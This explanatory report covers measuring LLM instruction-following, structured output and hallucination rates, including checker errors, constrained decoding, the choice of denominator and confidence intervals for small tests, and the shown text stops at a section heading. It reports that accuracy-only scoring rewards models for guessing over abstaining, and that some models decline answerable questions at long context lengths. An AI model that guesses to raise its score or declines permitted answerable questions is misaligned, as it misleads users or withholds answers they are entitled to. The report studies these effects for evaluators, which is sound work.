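IFEval++ has ten versions of each of the 541 IFEval prompts: the original and nine variants written by a language model. Three variants only reword the request. Three add a further requirement, which the scoring program does not check. The last three change a detail, so that "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words". The measure, reliable@10, is the share of the 541 prompts for which a model passes all ten versions. GPT-5 scored 78.4%, a relative drop of 18.3% from its IFEval accuracy.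 The largest relative drop among 46 models was 61.8%, for the very small Qwen3-0.6B, which fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Any imperfect model does worse when it has to pass ten tests instead of one, so these drops are easy to misread. If GPT-5 passed each version 95.9% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten about 66% of the time. It did better because its failures cluster in certain groups. The 18.3% drop therefore doesn't mean that a small change of wording makes GPT-5 fail nearly a fifth of the time. It passed all four versions in 90.4% of groups when tested on the original and its three rewordings, and in 86.5% when the added requirements replaced the rewordings.

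Repeating the original prompt gives a better comparison. Dong and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B each original prompt ten times, with random variation in its replies. It passed all ten attempts on 85.6% of prompts, but passed all ten versions of a prompt in only 71.0% of groups. The changes to the prompt therefore seem to matter beyond ordinary randomness, although some variants are slightly harder.

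JSON was among the less reliable constraints. GPT-5 met it 88.8% of the time, but met it in all ten versions in only 52.9% of groups. The second figure seems to come from only 17 groups, since every group score for JSON in the paper's breakdown is a multiple of one seventeenth. Even so, the gap suggests that if one employee wrote all fifty test items in a similar style, the company would learn little about how reliably the model keeps to the format when customers phrase things differently.

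### When the checker is wrong

Some failures on IFEval came from errors in the benchmark. Dong and colleagues revised 49 of the 541 prompts because the prompt, the checking program and its settings were inconsistent. In 29 of them, the prompt required all capitals or all lowercase, but the program also required English, a requirement missing from the prompt. Another prompt required at least four uses of the "#" character, but the program could count only the letters a to z. Several prompts were impossible to satisfy, such as one that told the model to repeat a request containing commas and also to avoid commas.

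A program can misjudge responses when its settings don't match the prompt. One prompt required the letter "o" at least six times, but the program's settings required fewer than six, so a response that followed the instruction would fail and one that ignored it could pass. Another prompt required at least five sections, but the program accepted only exactly five, so a response with six would fail even though the prompt allowed it.

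The revised prompts make up 9% of the benchmark, more than twice GPT-5's failure rate of 4.1% on the corrected version. Many of the faults would rarely change a verdict. But when strong models differ by a percentage point or two on the uncorrected prompts, the faults could explain the difference.

Writing thousands of variants could introduce more mismatches, so Dong and colleagues built a validity checker to filter them. The checker is a language model, GPT-5-mini, that reads each prompt with the code of its checking programs and looks for conflicts between them. To test it, they had another model insert errors. The checker caught 898 of 900 flawed cases, but they had refined its instructions on those same cases. On 3,000 further flawed cases, it caught 2,997. They report a precision of 90.0% on the original IFEval prompts, and many of the prompts it flagged there turned out to be faulty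 or ambiguous. The test is convincing for errors that a model inserts on request, but accidental errors may be subtler.

Later audits suggest that checkers err mostly by failing good replies. *Logical AI OS* (2026) had two AI auditors review 214 verdicts from a format checker, and the auditors agreed with each other on 87.4% of them. The checker had reported 94 violations of requests about a reply's structure, such as the number of items in a list. The first auditor judged only 30 of these correct. Another 49 were plain checker errors, such as failing to recognise numbered lists as lists or to count the elements of a JSON array as items. In the remaining 15, the checker had tested for something other than what the prompt required. Verdicts on simpler matters, such as length and forbidden characters, were largely reliable, and a sample of 60 passes contained no checker errors.

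Two other projects found the same tendency. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests coding agents, reports 28 defects in its own checks. Of these, 24 failed correct work and 2 passed incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. One useful warning sign was that several separately written solutions agreed with each other but not with the expected answer. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), researchers instructed an automated verifier to judge conservatively. A manual audit found no clear violations and traced every disagreement to that strictness.

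Programs that check answers show the same pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training. In one audit of 226,000 rejected replies, 38.5% were correct. The checker had usually rejected these because of language, formatting or notation, for example by treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different. The direction of error depends on what a checker tests, though, and tests for computer programs tend to accept faulty code instead.

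False failures could bias the company's comparison. Suppose the original model often put a harmless blank line before the opening bracket, the checker rejected those replies, and fine-tuning removed the blank line. The violation rate would fall even though neither version had caused a problem. With only 18 flagged replies in the two runs, someone can read them all in a few minutes. Running every reply through the company's own software would be better still, because the format exists to make replies work there.

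### Valid objects with wrong values

An object can pass even a perfect format check and still contain wrong values. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured both format compliance and the accuracy of the values. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and asked for a JSON object in reply. The benchmark has 5,000 items based on Wikipedia passages, 209 on scanned documents and 115 on recorded meetings. The models received the scans and recordings as transcripts, so that differences in image or speech processing would not affect the scores.

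The scoring program first checks that a reply parses, then that it is an object or a list, then that it satisfies the schema. If the reply passes, the program breaks it into individual values and compares each with a reference. On the Wikipedia items, the median model satisfied the schema 97.5% of the time, but the best model, GLM-4.7, got only 83.0% of the values exactly right. GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema on 99.97% of these items but returned an entirely correct object on 48.6%. One reply about a meeting changed a target market's age range from "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35", an error that no schema would catch.

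Exact matching makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. "United States" scores zero where the reference has "American", and so do correct items in a different order. A softer measure that credits shared words puts GLM-4.7 at 88.4%. The researchers may also have a stake in the results, since their e-mail addresses contain the name of Interfaze, a tested model that came sixth overall.

A reply that fails the schema scores zero on content, even if every value in it is right. This makes sense for a company whose software would reject the reply anyway, but the accuracy figure then mixes format errors with content errors. Dividing a model's accuracy by its rate of valid replies gives its accuracy among valid replies alone. GLM-4.7 scored 83.0% overall with 97.2% valid replies, or about 85.4% among those. The weakest model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 69.3% overall with 85.8% valid replies, or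 about 80.8% among those. Counting only valid replies shrinks the gap between the two models from 13.7 points to less than 5.

Under this rule, fine-tuning that taught a model only the schema would still raise its score for correct values. A company that uses the rule should therefore publish the share of valid replies alongside the accuracy. Choosing the denominator for a hallucination rate raises a similar problem.

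### Constrained decoding

Developers can also prevent many format violations with constrained decoding. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In constrained decoding, software sets the probability of any token that can't lead to a valid reply to zero, then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose a model would begin its reply with "Sure" 60% of the time, an opening curly bracket 30% of the time and something else 10% of the time. If the reply has to be a JSON object, the software leaves only the bracket, whose probability becomes 100%.

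The method guarantees that a finished reply follows whatever rules the software enforces, but not that its contents are true. A reply that reaches its length limit can still break off partway. A provider's setting for enforcing a schema may not provide the same guarantee. When Singh and colleagues turned on such settings for the meeting transcripts, the share of valid replies rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. They had capped replies at 2,048 tokens, which may explain some of the failures.

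Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes answers worse. *The Constraint Tax*, which found that small models gave more valid replies but fewer right answers, has the most striking evidence that it does. In one of its tests, a small Qwen model turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without constrained decoding, but 91.5% were right when the model had only written instructions about the format, compared with 48.0% when software enforced it. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting's length. For example, a request for 30 minutes with Leo became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

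Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that the method itself is harmless. Let *p* be the probability that a model writes the correct answer in the required format without any constraint. At each step *t* of that answer, let *Z*ₜ be the total probability of the tokens the software permits. With constrained decoding, the probability of the correct answer becomes *p* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ), which is at least *p* because no *Z* is greater than 1. If the model above writes the correct object 27% of the time, and the software removes tokens only at the first step, where *Z* is 0.3, the probability rises to 90%.

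The proof assumes the same prompt and the same reasoning before the answer. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure, which explains part of the disagreement. In the main experiment of *The Constraint Tax*, accuracy fell by nearly nine points when the researchers credited correct answers in malformed replies. It fell by one point, from 12.0% to 11.0%, when they counted only answers that software could use.

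The calendar result is harder to explain in this way because all the unconstrained replies were already valid. If the software had enforced only the rules those replies met, it would have had almost nothing to remove, and the entries should have been nearly the same. Something else probably differed. For example, the software may have enforced a field order that the validity check did not require. That would still be a drawback for a developer using the same software, but not of constrained decoding in general. The test also covered only one small model.

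In their own experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found that the larger drop in scores comes from making a model reason inside a JSON object. On a task that involved joining the last letters of four words, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters averaged 77% when it had to put its reasoning in a JSON field. When it reasoned in ordinary text and put only the answer into JSON, it scored 89.6% without constrained decoding and 91.6% with it. The software also required the answer to have exactly four letters, and rules of that kind gave more consistent gains than enforcing the format alone.

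*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), by several of the same researchers, found that imposing the format too early cut the model's reasoning short and lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems by more than 30%. Waiting until the model had finished reasoning avoided the problem. The loss of accuracy is probably small for short answers copied from a product manual, which need little reasoning. In the three larger models that Singh and colleagues tested, enforcing the schema changed the accuracy of values by −0.7 to +3.3 points.

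Constrained decoding hides what fine-tuning taught a model about format, because the software blocks every departure from the schema. If the company had used it in both runs, violations would have been roughly zero before and after fine-tuning, whether or not the training examples had any effect. The company therefore has to test both versions with constrained decoding off to learn whether fine-tuning taught the format, and with its product settings to learn what customers will receive. If those settings include constrained decoding, the drop from 14 violations to 4 has little practical value, and the company should choose between the two versions by the content of their replies.

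## Which replies are counted in the denominator

To compare the two versions by the content of their replies, the company needs a hallucination rate for each. In this invented example, its test produced 3 hallucinated replies before fine-tuning and 6 afterwards. Using the same labels, the company could divide these counts by at least four different denominators.

| Denominator | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
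|---|---|---|
| All replies | 3 of 50 (6%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Readable replies (no format violation) | 3 of 36 (8%) | 6 of 46 (13%) |
| Attempted answers (readable, not an abstention) | 3 of 34 (9%) | 6 of 41 (15%) |
| Readable replies that were not correct | 3 of 5 (60%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |

The first rate is the chance that a customer's question leads to a false answer. If the company's software discards unreadable replies, the second is the chance that a reply the customer sees is false. The third is the chance that an answer is false, given that the model tried to answer. The fourth is high if the model usually makes something up when it does not give a correct answer, and low if it usually declines.

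The first three rates rise after fine-tuning and the fourth falls, so two testers could disagree about whether the model improved. The fourth falls because abstentions rose from 2 to 5, slightly faster than hallucinated replies. This fall is also fragile because the denominator before fine-tuning was only 5. One more abstention then would have made the earlier rate 3 of 6, or 50%, and all four rates would have risen.

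### The AA-Omniscience definition

The fourth denominator may look odd, but a widely quoted benchmark uses it. AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, asks models short, difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, without documents or web search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how another model sorts the answers into four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

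incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The benchmark also has an index, which subtracts the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones, divides by the number of questions and multiplies by 100. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions count as zero.

The current version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026, and Artificial Analysis calls its index the Net Score. The firm removed "saturated" questions, which had become so easy that they no longer separated models, so most models' scores fell. The test now has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000 in the original, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

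Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version of the benchmark at its highest setting, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a Net Score of 67. The difference between those figures is the share of questions answered wrongly, about 12%. The benchmark defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all replies that were not correct, so the rate is about 12 in 21, or 57%. This does not mean that the model gets more than half of its facts wrong, because the denominator excludes correct answers.

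Conversely, the share of all questions a model answers wrongly is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions it did not answer correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, had a hallucination rate of 26% in Jackson and colleagues' original test, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. It therefore gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84%, or about 22% of all questions. Fable 5.2 has more than twice Haiku's hallucination rate but gave wrong answers about half as often, and on a harder set of questions.

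With this denominator, a tester can't lower the hallucination rate by padding the test with easy questions. If the company added fifty easy questions and the fine-tuned model got them all right, the rate over all replies would halve, from 12% to 6%, but the AA-Omniscience rate would stay at 6 of 11 because it excludes correct answers. The AA-Omniscience rate is therefore useful for learning how a model behaves at the limits of its knowledge.

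The same property means that a model's hallucination rate can, perversely, rise when it correctly answers questions it used to decline. If the fine-tuned model had correctly answered the 5 questions it declined, it would still have made 6 false statements, but its AA-Omniscience rate would have risen from 55% to 100%. Learning more answers can also lower a model's score on the firm's overall Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose about 0.14 for hallucination.

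The Net Score avoids this problem, but the tester still has to decide what to do with format violations. Fine-tuning raises the model's score from 56 to 58 if they count as zero, but lowers it from 78 to 63 if they are left out.

### Why accuracy alone favours guessing

Many tests report only the share of correct answers, not a hallucination rate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that this is one reason models continue to hallucinate. Guessing an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while answering "I don't know" always scores zero. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will look better than an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

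OpenAI illustrates this with two of its models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

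The older o4-mini is two points more accurate than the other model, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI defines the hallucination rate as the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is 75% for o4-mini and 26% for the other model. Artificial Analysis' definition would give 99% and 33%. The two models may not know the same facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guessing, but it does show that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates.

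The accompanying paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), makes the argument formally. If a correct answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, abstaining is never the best choice, because any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was IFEval, where refusals accounted for the whole gap that Becker and colleagues found between two of their models.

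The proof shows which behaviour earns the most points, but not how much of any model's guessing came from developers pursuing those points. OpenAI writes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Still, anyone who chooses between versions of a model faces the incentive. If the company had looked only at correct replies, it would have chosen the fine-tuned version.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. The tester chooses a confidence threshold *t* and sets the penalty at *t* / (1 − *t*). If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The model should therefore answer when it is more than *t* confident and decline otherwise. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50% and 9 at 90%. At 75% the formula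 gives 3, though the paper prints 2.

The Net Score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Artificial Analysis instructs models to answer only if they are confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it doesn't tell them the size of the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the penalty, because its size affects when a model should decline to answer.

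The penalty, *k*, is the number of correct replies the company would give up to avoid one hallucinated reply. If format violations and abstentions score zero, the original model scores 31 − 3*k* and the fine-tuned model 35 − 6*k*. The fine-tuned model scores higher at a penalty of 1 (29 to 28) and lower at a penalty of 3 (17 to 22). The scores are equal at a penalty of 4/3, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 57%. On these results, a company that would set the penalty for a false answer about a warranty above 4/3 should prefer the original model, leaving aside whether differences this small could be chance.

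### Models that decline too often

A model can also reduce its hallucination rate by declining to answer. If it replied "I can't find that in the documents" to all fifty questions, its hallucination rate over all replies would be zero, but it would be useless to customers. The rate among attempted answers would be undefined, since the denominator would be zero.

Subtracting wrong answers from right ones does not always give a low rank to a model that declines every question. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have scored 0 on their original index, placing it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions, and all but one attempted at least 65%. On the company's easier test, a score of 0 would be far below the scores of 56 and 58.

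The current rankings still show why a low hallucination rate should be reported with another figure. Two Gemini 4 models share the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%. Its name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so it can hold far fewer facts than the leading systems. It presumably answers few questions correctly and declines most of the rest.

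A hallucination rate of zero is hard to interpret when models get credit for declining to answer. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, wrote software to generate a long reference work about a fictional universe, with 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures. Five models received extracts of between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens, but only two could take the longest. Some questions asked for a fact in the extract, some for a fact that appeared nowhere, and some contained a false premise, such as the wrong width for a star. The models received 5,760 questions about absent facts and did not invent an answer to any of them.

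Eliav points out that this result can't distinguish a model that checked the text and found nothing from one that declined automatically, because declining is the correct response in both cases. The false-premise questions suggest that some models became reluctant to answer. The text contained the true value, so a model could have corrected the mistake. Claude Haiku declined none of these questions with the shortest extracts but 90% at 128,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 15% at the shortest length and 79% at the longest.

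Questions that can be answered from the extract show whether a model avoids inventing facts simply by declining everything. With extracts of up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of these questions correctly, so the absence of invented facts is good evidence of honesty at those lengths. The evidence is weaker at 512,000 tokens. With the extract in one common text layout, Sonnet 5 failed a third of the answerable questions, and in three-quarters of those failures it replied that it had insufficient information. It therefore declined about a quarter of the answerable questions.

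As Eliav notes, a model that abstains readily still protects customers from false answers, but the company needs to know how many answerable questions go unanswered as a result. The company labels a reply as an abstention whether or not the documents contained the answer, so the table can't show whether the rise from 2 abstentions to 5 is good or bad. If the documents contained the answers to most of the 5 questions, fine-tuning probably made the model too cautious. If they contained none, all 5 abstentions were correct. The company can tell these cases apart by adding one label for whether the documents contain the answer, and its test should include enough questions of both kinds.

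### What to do with unreadable replies

The company has no label for truth on 14 replies from before fine-tuning and 4 from afterwards.

The simplest option is to exclude the unreadable replies, which gives the rates of 8% and 13% in the second row of the first table. The company would get the same rates for all fifty replies if it assumed that unreadable replies contained false claims as often as readable ones did. That assumption may be wrong, because a model may break the format more often on long or difficult questions, which are also the ones it is most likely to get wrong. Excluding replies also means comparing the versions on different sets of questions, since one version has 36 readable replies and the other has 46.

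*A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2026) shows how much exclusion can matter, although the researchers did not drop items for being unreadable. They asked ten base models 200 questions about events in 2020 and 2022, such as who won Wimbledon, and collected 150 replies to each. The models had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers wanted to know whether correct replies to a question resemble one another more than hallucinated ones do, so they needed some of each. For each model, they dropped every question with fewer than five correct replies or fewer than five hallucinated ones.

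This rule removed 12% of the questions for one model and 41.5% for Yi-1.5-9B. It makes sense for studying resemblance, but the paper also reports hallucination rates for the remaining questions, which are hard to compare. A model that never hallucinated would have had all its questions dropped. Yi's reported rate is 86.9%. Its rate over all 200 questions would be about 92% if nearly all its replies to the dropped questions were wrong, and about 51% if nearly all were right. The high rate on the remaining questions makes the higher figure more likely, but the published table doesn't distinguish the two cases.

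The labels in this study also differ from the company's. Ricco and colleagues' judge counted a reply as hallucinated when it did not answer the question, even if it stated nothing false. The researchers left out "I don't know" replies, but these were fewer than 1% of the total.

Another approach is to count unreadable replies as failures. This is reasonable for a success rate, since a reply that the software can't use has failed whatever it says. Singh and colleagues gave zero to replies that broke their schema for the same reason. Counting such replies as hallucinations is harder to justify. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) did so in *Hatevolution*, which tested whether models could recognise hate speech. They told each model to classify a text as "respectful" or "toxic", and counted any other reply as a hallucination, even one that only repeated the instruction. The company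 would call these replies format violations. If it counted only these as hallucinations, its rate would fall from 28% before fine-tuning (14 of 50) to 8% afterwards (4 of 50), and a well-formed reply with a false claim about the warranty would not count.

Even with that definition, the rate depended heavily on the counting rule. Part of the test used 341 pairs of sentences, in which the second sentence replaced a word from the first with a recently coined one. In the main results, a pair counted as a hallucination only if the model followed the instruction for the first sentence but not for the second. By this rule, a small DeepSeek model hallucinated on 1.17% of pairs. Counting a failure on either sentence raised the figure to 98.82%. The model had failed on both sentences in about 96% of pairs, and the first rule treated those pairs as free of hallucination.

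Di Bonaventura and colleagues then excluded the same kinds of reply when they measured how well the models classified texts. On one set of 3,729 texts, only about 20 of the DeepSeek model's replies (0.54%) were usable. It scored 0.3750 on those, slightly above the 0.3739 scored by a model whose replies were usable 96% of the time. The paper reports the share of usable replies next to each score, so readers can see that DeepSeek's score is based on too few replies to mean much.

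A person can also read the replies that the software can't. Eliav used a version of this approach in another experiment, where models wrote essays under as many as 160 rules. Software flagged 72 of the 4,800 replies for repeating themselves. Of these, 43 contained a complete essay that followed the rules, mixed with leaked planning notes or duplicate text, so Eliav extracted and rescored the essays. The other 29 never reached the required closing sentence and counted as failures. The decision changed no result by more than a few tenths of a percentage point, because so few replies were involved.

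The unreadable replies could change the conclusion of the company's test. If nobody checks them for false claims, the company can honestly report only a range of hallucination rates, from the rate if none of them contained a false claim to the rate if all of them did.

| Hallucination rate over all fifty replies | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No unreadable reply contained a false claim | 3 of 50 (6%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |
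| Every unreadable reply contained a false claim | 17 of 50 (34%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

The ranges overlap, so the labels do not show whether the model became more or less likely to make false claims on these fifty questions. The change could be anything from a rise of 14 percentage points to a fall of 22. The extremes are unlikely, but the apparent rise could disappear without them. Both versions would have a rate of 12% if 3 of the original model's 14 unreadable replies (21%) contained false claims and none of the fine-tuned model's 4 did. By comparison, 8% of the original model's readable replies contained false claims.

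The ranges are even wider for the AA-Omniscience rate, because an unreadable reply could also be an abstention, which would enlarge the denominator. The rate could be anywhere from 16% (3 of 19) to 89% (17 of 19) before fine-tuning, and from 40% to 67% afterwards. The company can therefore learn almost nothing from the reported fall from 60% to 55%.

Checking only some of the unreadable replies would narrow the ranges. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of loose scoring, that 9 of the 14 unreadable replies before fine-tuning and 1 of the 4 afterwards were valid objects below a greeting. A program could remove the greeting and pass these ten to the usual labeller. If the labeller found false claims in 2 of the 9 and none in the other, the range would be 10% to 20% before fine-tuning and 12% to 18% afterwards. The company still wouldn't know whether the rate had risen or fallen. To find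 out, it would have to read the last eight replies, and it should, because there are so few. Ranges are more useful in a test with thousands of replies, or where replies broke off before any claim a person could check.

If the software rejects every malformed reply, this uncertainty does not affect what customers saw. False claims in those replies never reached anyone, so the share of questions that led to a visible false answer did rise from 6% to 12% in the test. The ranges matter for judging whether fine-tuning made the model less truthful or only made its existing errors visible. To answer both questions, the company should label each malformed reply for its content as well as its form.

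Some replies never arrive because the connection to the model fails or the provider blocks the question. Artificial Analysis retries failed requests up to 30 times and has a person review any that still fail. It does not publish results that persistent failures have distorted. Retrying after a failed connection is harmless, but retrying whenever a reply breaks the format would hide the violations the company wants to count.

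### The counts to publish

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Using archived copies of the announcement page, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the figure dropped to 2% later that day and was back at 4.2% by the next. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate of the models' performance. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report on the model did not even give the number of test items.

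A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. Its questions differ from OpenAI's, so denominators alone don't explain the gap between 4.2% and 51%, and outsiders can't work out how much of it they do explain. A rate of 4.2% could mean 1 false answer in 24 or 42 in 1,000, and the total could include all questions or only those the model attempted.

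A short set of counts, published separately for each version of the model, would let readers calculate whichever rate they prefer:

- the number of test items, and the number of replies collected for each
- the number of items or replies dropped, with the rule for dropping them, and the number of retries
- format violations, with the number that someone read and the content labels those received
- correct replies, and partially correct ones if the labels allow them
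- hallucinated replies
- abstentions, divided by whether the answer was available to the model

The first five classes of reply must not overlap, and together with the dropped and missing replies they should add up to the number of replies requested. If a malformed reply also has a content label, the report should list that label under format violations and not add it to the main count of hallucinated replies, so that the reply isn't counted twice.

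The company would publish the raw counts for each model before calculating any rates. The original model gave one reply to each of 50 items, with no retries and none dropped. Of those replies, 14 violated the format and were not read, 31 were correct, 3 were hallucinated and 2 were abstentions. Of the fine-tuned model's 50 replies, 4 violated the format, 35 were correct, 6 were hallucinated and 5 were abstentions.

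## How precisely fifty test items fix a rate

Every count in the invented test comes from one set of fifty questions. With a different fifty, the company would probably have counted a different number of errors from the same model. The fine-tuned model's 6 hallucinated replies are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 24%, even if every label is right.

### The binomial model

Imagine all the questions that customers might ask, and suppose the model would hallucinate on a share *p* of them. This is the true rate, which the company wants to know but can't observe. If the *n* test items are independent random draws from those questions, the number of hallucinated replies follows a binomial distribution. The probability of getting exactly *k* of them is

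C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. If the true rate is 12%, a test of fifty items gives exactly 6 hallucinated replies only 17% of the time. It gives between 2 and 10 about 95% of the time, so the company could easily have reported a rate of 4% or 20% for the same model.

The company has the reverse problem of estimating the rate from the count. A true rate of 6% would produce six or more hallucinated replies in about 8% of tests, and a true rate of 20% would produce six or fewer in about 10%. Neither result would be very surprising, but a true rate of 2% would almost never produce six.

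A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that is meant to produce intervals containing the true rate about 95% of the time, if the company repeated the test many times with new items. The share of intervals that actually contain the true rate is called the method's coverage. A method with a nominal level of 95% and a coverage of 85% makes the test look more precise than it is.

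### Formulas for the interval

The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped normal curve. About 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the interval around an observed rate *r* is

*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. For 6 hallucinated replies in 50, it is 4.6 percentage points, and the interval runs from 3.0% to 21.0%.

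This formula computes its margin from the observed rate, which is uncertain. If a test turns up too few hallucinations by chance, the observed rate is too low and the margin is too narrow, so the interval can easily miss the true rate.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, computes the margin from each candidate true rate instead. It contains every *p* for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated as √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). Solving the resulting quadratic equation for *x* hallucinated replies gives

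(*x* + *z*²/2 ± *z* × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²)

where *z* is 1.96. For 6 in 50, the interval is 5.6% to 23.8%. Its centre is 14.7% instead of 12%. As Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, explains, the centre is what the company would get by adding about four imaginary replies to the test, half of them hallucinated. The Agresti-Coull interval simplifies this further by applying the normal formula after adding two replies of each kind. That turns 6 in 50 into 8 in 54 and gives 5.3% to 24.3%, which anyone can check on a pocket calculator.

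A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, then after *x* hallucinated replies in *n* the plausibility of each rate follows a Beta(1 + *x*, 1 + *n* − *x*) distribution. For the company this is Beta(7, 45), and the middle 95% of it runs from 5.7% to 23.9%. Unlike a confidence interval, this range has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior. Under the same distribution, the probability that the true rate exceeds 10% is about 75%.

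The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its coverage never falls below 95%, but it is usually wider than necessary. The table gives all four intervals for the company's 6 hallucinated replies and 4 format violations after fine-tuning, and for a count of zero.

| Method | 6 in 50 | 4 in 50 | 0 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.0% to 21.0% | 0.5% to 15.5% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 5.6% to 23.8% | 3.2% to 18.8% | 0% to 7.1% |
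| Beta, uniform prior | 5.7% to 23.9% | 3.3% to 18.9% | 0.05% to 7.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 4.5% to 24.3% | 2.2% to 19.2% | 0% to 7.1% |

Changing the denominator also changes the interval. As a share of attempted answers, the fine-tuned model's rate is 6 of 41, with a Wilson interval of 7% to 28%. By the AA-Omniscience definition, the rate is 6 of 11, which uses only eleven of the fifty test items, and the interval is 28% to 79%.

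Before fine-tuning, the company counted 3 hallucinated replies in 50, which gives a Wilson interval of 2% to 16%. This interval overlaps the later one, but overlap is a poor test of whether the rate changed, particularly when both versions answered the same questions, a case that needs a paired test.

### When the count is zero

If a model makes no errors on fifty test items, its true error rate could still be as high as about 7%. If customers ask 10,000 questions a month, that could mean about 700 failures. The normal formula does not reflect this uncertainty, because with no observed errors it gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width.

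If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after *n* items without a failure, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. For fifty items, this limit is 6%. The figure of 7% is slightly higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for each end, which changes the 3 to about 3.7.

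Counts of format violations are often zero. In *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to carry out operations on data structures, such as adding items to a queue and removing them, and used software to enforce a JSON schema on the answers. To check that the software worked, they counted parsing failures in 30 replies for each combination of nine models and six kinds of data structure. They found none in any of the 54 combinations.

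Each cell alone is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%. A model that failed 5% of the time on one kind of structure would still have a 21% chance of producing no violations in that cell. He and colleagues pool the cells and report no violations in 1,620 trials, which lowers the limit to 0.23%. But that limit applies to the average over all the models and structures they tested. For any one model, there are only 180 replies, and the limit is 2%. The pooled result is good evidence that the software generally works, but much weaker evidence about how a particular model performs on a particular task.

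### How well the intervals perform in small tests

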